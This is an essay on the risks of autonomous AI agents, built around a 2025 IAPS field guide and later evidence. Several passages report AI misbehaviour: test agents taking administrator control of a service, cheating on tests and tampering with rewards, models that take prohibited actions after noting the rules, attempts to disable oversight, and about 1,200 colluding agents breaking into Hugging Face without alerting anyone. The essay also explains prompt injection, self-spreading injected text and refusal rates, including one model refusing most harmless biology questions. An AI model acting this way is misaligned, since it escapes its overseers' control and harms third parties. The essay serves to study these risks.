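# Risks from Autonomous AI Agents in the 2025 IAPS Field Guide

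## The Field Guide and its argument that autonomy raises risk

An AI agent is an AI system that can pursue goals in the world with little or no explicit instruction about how to do so. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent given a goal, such as repairing a faulty program or booking a trip, works out the steps, carries them out with its tools, checks the results and continues. Most current agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model like those behind chatbots. Companies first used agents in customer service, software development and computer security, and agents have since become far more capable. Researchers disagree about how dangerous they are and how much of the danger comes from their autonomy.

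In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the case for concern about autonomous AI agents in *AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide*. The guide's three authors are Jam Kraprayoon, a policy researcher with a background in public sector reform; Zoe Williams, the managing director of IAPS, who oversees its research teams; and Rida Fayyaz, who managed technical projects at Tesla and Apple for seven years and holds a master's degree in public policy. IAPS says in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, is nonpartisan and takes no money from for-profit organizations.

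The three wrote for researchers and technologists in government, industry and civil society, as an introduction to a field in which they thought too few people were working. Much of the guide concerns remedies, of five kinds: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, and societal integration. The chapter on risk takes up only about five pages and contains no new experiments. It divides the risks into four groups:

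- malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm, for instance by spreading disinformation or attacking computers;
- accidents and loss of control, from ordinary malfunctions to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it;
- security risks, in which an outsider interferes with an agent through its tools, its memory or other agents;
- other systemic risks, which arise only once agents are widespread, such as job losses and power concentration (a small group gaining economic or political power that others can no longer check).

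The groups overlap. A thief who hijacks a company's agent to steal from the company belongs in both the first and the third.

### What makes a system an agent

The Field Guide treats agency as a matter of degree and judges it by three criteria. The first is complexity, meaning the ability to pursue long-term, loosely specified goals in open-ended settings. The second is directness of impact, meaning that the system changes things itself instead of giving information to a person who then acts. The third is adaptability to unforeseen circumstances. An image classifier has little agency by these criteria, while OpenAI's Operator, an early 2025 agent that uses a web browser, has considerably more. The Field Guide draws the criteria partly from work led by Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of alarming forecasts about AI, so the two sides do not disagree about the definition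 of agency.

A foundation model on its own only produces output, usually text. Scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan, turns some of that output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the process as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. If the goal is to repair a program, the model might first output a request to run the program's tests. The scaffolding runs them and returns the error message. The model then produces a change to the code, and the scaffolding applies it and runs the tests again.

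Four components let AI agents carry out longer jobs. The model plans by breaking a goal into smaller ones, and it revises the plan when something goes wrong. Its short-term memory is the limited text it can take in at once, and its long-term memory is usually an external database that the agent can search. Tools include web search, programs the agent can run and connections to other companies' software. Agents can also work with other agents, either in teams of specialists or by handing parts of a job to sub-agents.

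Reid and colleagues also describe checkpoints at which a person must approve an action before the software carries it out. These checkpoints matter for risk because an operator can make the same model more or less autonomous by removing or adding them.

### The steps of the argument

The Field Guide's argument that autonomy raises risk starts by distinguishing what a system is able to do from what it has the opportunity to do. The Field Guide calls such an opportunity, for example access to a bank account, an affordance, a term it takes from Lee Sharkey and colleagues. The same model can carry very different risks depending on its affordances. A model that can only write about fraud when it has no tools can commit fraud once it has a bank login and permission to make payments. Testing the model alone is therefore not enough to judge how dangerous an agent is.

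Agents also pose more risk than chatbots because they can act without a person carrying out each step. Someone who gets bad or harmful advice from a chatbot still has to act on it, and may lack the skill or patience, or hold back out of doubt or conscience. An agent's mistakes take effect without that intermediate step. A criminal directing an agent no longer needs the expertise to carry out each step, which is why the Field Guide predicts that agents will worsen cyberattacks in particular. If an outsider hijacks an agent, the result is an unauthorized action rather than just false text.

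Agents' speed and the length of their tasks add to this risk, because an agent can take many consequential actions before anyone notices that the first was wrong. Reid and colleagues cite the same concern from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which says that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Approval checkpoints restore some of those opportunities, but they slow the agent down, and saving time is the main reason to use one.

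Agents also interact with other agents, and the result can be bad even when each one behaves well. The guide cites a study in which Lewis Hammond and colleagues simulated encounters between two self-driving cars. Both had the goal of driving safely, but one followed American conventions for giving way and the other followed Indian ones. They crashed in 77.5% of the simulations. The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organizations because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no single organization's controls can cover the whole system.

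These steps are mostly sound, but they show only that an agent can turn a given error, abuse or hijacking into a larger harm than a chatbot can when everything else is equal, which it rarely is. The Field Guide notes that the tools through which an agent acts are also places to stop it. For example, a bank can refuse a payment, and a website can block a visitor. The steps also don't establish how often harm will occur or how large it will be. That depends on which affordances people give agents and how well agents perform over long tasks.

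### Reliability over long plans

The guide identifies unreliability as the main obstacle to wider use of agents. If every step of a plan carries some chance of failure and the agent cannot recover from an error, longer plans succeed less often. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
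|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will fail more often than not on 100-step plans. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would let it complete plans ten times as long with about the same success rate. Recovering from errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps notices and repairs nine of every ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

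This reduces accidents if the workload stays the same, since the share of 100-step tasks that fail drops from 63% to 10%. But operators who see that improvement will probably assign longer tasks and more of them. At 1,000 steps the failure rate is back at 63%, and ten times as many 100-step tasks at a 10% failure rate produce more failures in total than before.

The same improvement also makes deliberate harm more likely to succeed, raising the chance of completing a 100-step harmful plan from 37% to 90%. Unreliability also restrains attackers less than honest users. A hospital cannot use an agent that fails 63% of the time, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts without being caught has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once with the same agent.

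Real agents do not fit the formula neatly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, about 97% of the tasks would show mixed results. Failures evidently cluster in particular tasks, so an attacker gains less from trying again than the calculation implies, and an honest user can learn which jobs to trust an agent with. Still, anything that lets agents complete longer plans does so for both good and bad plans.

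### Task length, then and now

The Field Guide compiled its benchmark results in December 2024, when agents could not carry out most long plans. In METR's 2024 tests, agents completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that took people an hour or more. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistance, people answered 92% of questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%, though the GPT-4 figure came from a 2023 paper and was already out of date.

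The Field Guide contrasts these weaknesses with the growing length of the tasks that agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then calculated each agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had reached about 110 minutes.

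Progress since then has been faster. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already thought that forecast much too conservative. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 12 hours in ten months implies a doubling roughly every four months. The Opus 4.6 estimate is highly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end implies a doubling about every six and a half months.

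By May 2026 the test had few hard tasks left, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models' judgment lagged behind those abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

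A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for 12 hours. The human times come from people who were new to the task, as a recent hire would be, and the tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. The estimates also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling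 time by less than 10%, which makes the trend better established than any single horizon estimate.

Whether the trend holds outside the test matters more for risk. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that it does not. At an 80% success rate, projections based on METR's measurements gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. Naam derived those projections from a general index of AI capability, so the comparison is evidence against extrapolating the METR chart more than against the measurements themselves. Still, Naam says the gap is widening, because from June to October 2026 the tasks agents could complete at that success rate in OpenAI's own work lengthened far more slowly than extrapolations of the METR chart had predicted.

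AI agents can improve quickly on tests and more slowly in everyday work. Training works best where a computer can check the result, as Reid and colleagues explain, and everyday work offers fewer such checks. The guide's picture of agents that struggle with tasks longer than an hour is therefore obsolete, but its point about unreliability still holds for work that is messy or hard to judge. The risks will also grow at different rates, because a computer can check whether an agent has broken into a system but not whether it is running a company well.

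### Two opposing views

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that growing capability leads to danger as directly as this argument requires. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as the guide, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They think its effects could be large but will unfold over decades, and that people can stay in charge throughout. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting organizations to change how they work. The last stage is the slowest, especially where mistakes can kill, and benchmark scores provide little information about it.

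They also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that society should focus on limiting the power AI systems receive. They think people can keep control without watching every step. Engineers already use audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access, businesses lose money when their systems misbehave, and regulators can act where that incentive is too weak. Kapoor's reaction to METR's November 2026 results fit this view. Newsroom America reported that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

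"Power" in this sense is close to what the Field Guide calls affordances, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree about when organizations will grant AI systems access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organizations to withhold it until a system has earned it. In the Field Guide's darker scenario, companies grant access early because those that refuse fall behind their competitors.

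In their February 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, take a stronger position against autonomy than the guide does. They rank systems by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model chooses between options, selects tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They argue that risks to people increase at every level and that risks to safety are the most serious. They see benefits in partly autonomous systems that people can still control, but none that would justify the highest level.

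The Field Guide accepts nearly all of this reasoning but concludes instead that institutions should prepare for highly autonomous agents, which it expects to arrive. A ban would also be hard to apply. A coding agent that runs its own programs inside a sealed environment falls short of full autonomy on Mitchell's scale, but the same agent comes close to it with open internet access and no approval checkpoints. The customer often makes that change, not the developer, so a rule against developing such agents would also have to cover the people who deploy them.

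## Agents used by attackers and agents under attack

Criminals and spies also deploy agents, and they will ignore any rule about how much autonomy is safe. The Field Guide calls agents a "force multiplier" for them in disinformation, cyberattacks and dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons). An agent could scan a computer network, break in, secure its access and copy out the data, so its user would need less skill and do less work.

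Defenders can use the same agents. If an agent finds an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid, an attacker could exploit it or the grid's owner could repair it. Better agents therefore help both sides, and the danger depends on which side gains more.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The Field Guide casts doubt on whether this is enough, citing an experiment called *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). *AgentHarm* has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and variants bring the total to 440. Each task required an agent to use between two and eight simulated tools, such as web search and email. The researchers recorded whether the agent refused and how much of the task it completed. They also ran harmless versions of the tasks to see how well each agent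 performed when it had no reason to refuse.

With no attempt to get around the safeguards, the results varied widely between models. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests and earned 82.2% of the available score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest refusal rate, at 88.3%. The tasks were fairly easy, so the test measured compliance more than the ability to do serious damage.

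Some developers have since reported better results on AgentHarm. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of the test's requests in its reasoning mode and 4% in its non-reasoning mode.

A newer experiment with real phones is less reassuring. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 50 misuse tasks in commercial apps, worded as plain requests. A reviewer approved each step and blocked the final harmful one, such as sending a message. The agents completed 68.8% of the tasks on average, but their rates varied widely. An agent using GPT-5.4 refused 76% and completed 6%, while AutoGLM-Phone, whose model anyone can download, refused none and completed 96%. Sun and colleagues defined misuse by Chinese regulations, which cover some content that would be lawful elsewhere, such as posts against marriage.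 Still, in a larger test on recorded phone sessions, nearly every agent did best at online fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere.

Attackers can choose which model they use, so the average refusal rate matters less than the ability of the most capable model that will comply. Downloadable models can be run without an account that a provider could ban. One of those in the phone experiment averaged 58 seconds per task on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 78 seconds for a person.

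### What attackers have done with agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had built software that divided each attack into smaller jobs and assigned them to several copies of the agent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

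People chose the targets and approved the important steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords inside a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, with five to 20 minutes of human review.

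The campaign supports the Field Guide's claim about labor more than its claim about skill. The attackers were well-resourced professionals who could write their own software to direct the agents and knew what to approve. They also had to check the results, because the agents exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The 80–90% figure measures the agents' share of the work, but a few minutes of human judgment may have mattered more than hours of scanning.

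Later cases provide better evidence about skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that the same way of working had spread from state services to lone individuals. One French-speaking activist, working alone and without paying for any of the AI, used stolen access keys to attack European political parties and media. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. A criminal suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used agents for nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

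*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found similar but less dramatic evidence in a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so less skilled people were also getting substantial help. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Most used it to prepare for attacks, mainly by writing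 malicious software.

### How close are fully autonomous attacks?

IAPS took up this question in March 2026 with *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. In it, Ee, Rosen and colleagues describe a system that could run an entire cyber operation without human supervision, matching what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. It would need to break into well-defended networks and keep itself running by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. They suggest such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

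That range comes from extending two trends in agents' time horizons at a 50% success rate. Ee and colleagues set the target at one month of human work, about 192 hours. The first two rows below show their calculations. The third repeats the software calculation with METR's later test figures of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubling time of about four months.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Target reached |
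|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks: 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Cyber tasks: 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Software tasks: 12 hours, February 2026 | 4.0 | 4 months | Mid-2027 |

Progress has therefore probably been faster than even the 2028 end of the range implies, though the 12-hour figure is too imprecise to be certain. If we start from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, and use the slower doubling time this implies, we get late 2028 again. The 2030 date is based on a measurement from mid-2025, and cyber ability has risen steeply since. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the IAPS report, cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models went from almost no success on expert-level challenges to 60% within a few months in 2025.

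The assumptions behind the dates matter more than the arithmetic. A month may be too short a target, and raising it to six months would add 2.6 doublings. A 50% success rate may also be too low, since some steps in an attack allow only one attempt and a failure can expose the whole operation. At 80% reliability, the 6-hour-34-minute horizon in the first row falls to 55 minutes. A low success rate may still be enough for the many steps that attackers can easily repeat. The tests also omit some necessary abilities, such as staying hidden for months, and the complete system will arrive only when the slowest-improving ability is good enough.

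No public case yet meets the IAPS definition. The closest case in Anthropic's 2026 report is a Chinese-speaking group whose agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock and found more than a dozen possible flaws in one class of network equipment in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, but no attacker was directing them.

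### Turning an agent against its owner

Agents can also be attacked. The Field Guide argues that they have a larger attack surface than chatbots, meaning more points at which an outsider could interfere. These points include each tool, each connection to other software, and the agent's stored memory. An attacker could steal private information from that memory or alter it so that the agent mistakes the attacker for an authorized user.

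The most distinctive attack is prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to read the morning's email and draft replies. One message contains a line telling any AI that reads it to forward the company's contracts to an outside address. The model receives the worker's request and the message together as text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from the worker. If it follows the planted line, it outputs a command to forward the contracts, and the scaffolding runs that command with the worker's permissions.

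The theft requires an agent that reads text from strangers, has access to something valuable and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft, but an email assistant needs all three to be useful.

A compromised agent can also pass the instruction on to other agents. The Field Guide cites Morris II, an experimental "worm" targeting AI email assistants. Its planted text contained an instruction to repeat the same text in outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it and do the same. The guide also cites research on "infectious jailbreaks," in which one compromised agent spreads harmful behavior through a group.

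Text that instructs agents to pass it on can spread like an epidemic. If each compromised agent sends the text to *c* others, and each of those follows it with probability *p*, one agent compromises *cp* more on average. The attack grows if *cp* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. xAI reported that on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, attacks on Grok 4.1 succeeded 5% of the time in its reasoning mode and 1% without it. At those rates, an attack would grow if each compromised agent sent it to more than 20 others in reasoning mode, or more than 100 without it. An email assistant could easily reach that many. AgentDojo doesn't test self-copying text, so these figures only illustrate why a failure rate that is tolerable for one agent may be too high for a large network of them.

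Criminals already use prompt injection. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking thief who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system exposed the credentials it held, including keys to several AI providers' models, and the thief then ran further attacks at the victim's expense. Over about four days, the thief tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but never gained it.

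### Disinformation and biology

The Field Guide expects agents to spread disinformation on an unprecedented scale and to help people manipulate public opinion. Sun and colleagues found few obstacles to spreading disinformation. Their tasks included publishing invented facts and false emergency rumors. When they tested only the agent's first response, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 5.9% of the requests in that category, compared with 32.4% of those for harassment and abuse. Agents had more trouble with organized manipulation. In the test on recorded phone sessions, most did worst at tasks such as faking reviews or filing bulk reports against a rival, which required working through complicated menus.

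AI can evidently change people's minds when they agree to discuss a subject, but propagandists have difficulty getting them to do so. Autonomous agents might help, because they could run many accounts, find receptive people and start conversations at little cost. Neither study tested this, and the phone experiment shows only that agents can post and send messages, not that anyone believes them.

Public evidence on biology is even more limited, partly because publishing the details would be dangerous. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer says this about its current models and has tightened their safeguards. In September 2026 WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

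Developers' safeguards against biological misuse differ as widely as their safeguards against fraud. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of responses to biological research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the questions and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 92% of the harmless questions, the kind that people working on vaccines might ask. Refusal rates do not measure how much an answer would help someone make a weapon. An agent that works only on a computer still depends on people or automated laboratories for the physical work, so agents reduce the need for skill and labor less in biology than in hacking.

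### Whether defenders can keep up

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that protection against misuse belongs mainly downstream of the model, in places such as email filters, banks and software updates. It is often impossible to tell from a request for a persuasive message whether the user is a salesperson or a swindler. The phone experiment supports this. The commercial models other than GPT-5.4 mostly missed fraud because the requests looked like ordinary messages and posts. Downstream checks can also fail, as when an agent in one run invented a medical history and obtained a prescription from an online doctor.

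Software repair is the best test of the claim that defenders benefit equally, because both sides look for the same flaws. But after a defender finds a flaw, someone must write a fix and every organization that runs the software must install it, while an attacker needs only one organization that has not. Just Security notes that the discovery and exploitation of flaws have historically outpaced repair. Defenders may also have little time to react once an attacker is inside. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, an intruder using AI went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

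Well-staffed defenders can use AI too. Anthropic reported that its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. For smaller defenders, AI can add to the workload. Many people who maintain open-source software are volunteers, and one project, cURL, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports, according to Just Security. The Just Security article describes the effect on the overall balance between attackers and defenders as unclear, but expects local utilities, health care providers and volunteer maintainers to be the most exposed.

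In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues expect attacks by agents to be much harder to detect than conventional ones. They propose several layers of detection, including decoy systems that attract hostile agents, verifiable identities for legitimate ones and a center where AI and cloud companies would share warnings. One Russian espionage group has already used agents to check whether security products recognized its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. But agents' speed can also reveal them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, agents sent requests faster than any person could, and Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its service. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had no such record.

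On present evidence, autonomy probably helps attackers more where defenders are short of staff, and it is unclear which side gains more elsewhere. To test this, researchers could run a controlled trial in which novices and experienced hackers attack the same sealed network, with and without an agent, and record how many break in and how long they take. That would separate the effect on skill from the effect on labor, which counts of banned accounts cannot do. Researchers could also compare how long hospitals, utilities and small software projects take to install a fix with how soon attackers exploit the flaw. If attackers' times fall faster than defenders' do, autonomy is favoring the attackers, regardless of how many flaws each side finds.

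## Accidents and loss of human control

Agents can also cause harm when no attack is involved. The Field Guide groups ordinary accidents with loss of control, and its everyday examples don't show that loss of control is more than a kind of accident. In 2022 a Tesla employee died in a crash on a winding mountain road while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after paying full fare, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

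The chatbot gave advice and the customer acted on it, so it was hardly an agent by the guide's criterion of direct impact. The Tesla software acted directly by steering the car, but it did one narrow job with a person in the driver's seat. The two cases show that companies release unreliable AI and that people get hurt or lose money, but they are weak evidence about systems that pursue open-ended goals.

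The guide's example of simulated self-driving cars comes closer, because the harm came from the combination of cars rather than either car alone. But Hammond and colleagues deliberately gave the cars mismatched driving conventions, so their crash rate does not predict what would happen on roads where most drivers share the same rules. A common convention would remove the problem. The result is still a good reason to test agents together before releasing them.

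In a more recent accident, on July 4, 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI overloaded the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and it stopped working. OpenAI later reported that its engineers found agents had taken administrator control of the service. The engineers took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. Four days later, agents in the restarted tests broke into another company, although the earlier problem had looked like a malfunction that the engineers had fixed.

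### Two routes to losing control

Loss of control, in the guide's sense, leaves "no clear path to regaining control." The guide describes two ways it could happen.

The first kind of loss of control is gradual. An organization lets agents handle regulatory compliance, investments or budgets because they are faster or cheaper than people. The employees who used to do the work leave or fall out of practice. Going back would mean rehiring and retraining while competitors kept their savings, so managers keep the agents even if they have doubts. If the agents' decisions later turn out to be increasing inequality or damaging the environment, too many institutions may depend on them for anyone to switch them off.

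In a scenario called "Agents Run Amok," the guide describes agents that maintain thousands of shell companies for years after developers have stopped overseeing the agents. The agents start buying whatever looks cheap, including abandoned strip malls and small-town land, and drive up property prices. The guide doesn't present this as the most likely future, and the shell companies are a poor illustration of lost control. They need bank accounts, registrations and title deeds, so a bank, a registrar or a court could stop them. The scenario's competitive pressure to use agents is a stronger example, because a remedy exists but any company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors.

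The guide refers readers to a similar story by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in which automated companies come to deal mainly with each other. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, spending and support. If AI replaced people in those roles, that need would weaken even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. This is the slowest version of losing control, which gives people time to notice and object.

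The second route is rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves onto computing power they have obtained and resist shutdown. The guide takes this scenario from a threat model METR published in 2024 and compares it to a computer worm that takes over large numbers of machines, except that the agents could do more kinds of harm and would be harder to remove. Every step is difficult, because the agents would have to move a very large model out of a guarded system, find specialized chips to run it on, and have the money to rent the chips or the skill to steal access to them. Either renting or stealing could leave bills or network traffic for the owner to notice.

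Researchers now test parts of this chain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, includes escape scenarios used to check whether agents acquire resources or act to keep themselves running. Such tests can show that an agent is able to take these steps, but not that its copies would survive for long once cloud companies and police were trying to remove them.

### Three warning signs

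The guide suggests watching for three developments that would make loss of control more likely. The first is scheming, in which an agent pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides them. Leading models have sometimes done this in experiments, for instance by trying to disable oversight.

The second is specification gaming, which means earning a reward or passing a test in a way its designers did not intend. When the guide appeared, experiments had shown models progressing from harmless shortcuts to tampering with their own rewards, but only rarely. Cheating is now common in cybersecurity tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions during such tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke the rules. All of the models tried to cheat without being prompted to, according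 to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. It also warns that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if its rate stays constant, because a more capable model can find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

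Training can make agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software. It broke through the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Complex cheating of this kind became more frequent over one training run, and the rewards reinforced it.

The third warning sign is automated AI research. If agents could improve their successors, new abilities might arrive faster than developers could test them or build safeguards. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had described how it was using AI to speed up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

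Agents still do some parts of research badly. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the July break-in, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people could not have covered so much material in six days. METR later found that none of the AI tests designed by models was useful. AI has sped up the labor of research more than it has replaced researchers' judgment, so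 people still have a role in the process and could use it to slow research down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program using one specified flaw. To prove success, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

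Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in the shared software service, which OpenAI had just rebuilt, and started leaving messages there. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes and adopted conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

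Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and predicted that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. To find out how the grader worked, they began searching for Hugging Face login credentials, which might give them access to records of earlier tests. On July 10, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part.

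METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to check the classifications in detail. The main motive was learning about the grader for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work for around 30. The agents' effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained their flags. They could have submitted the flags they had on the first day and received full marks.

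Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. No agent alerted a person, and METR's search found at most six that considered it.

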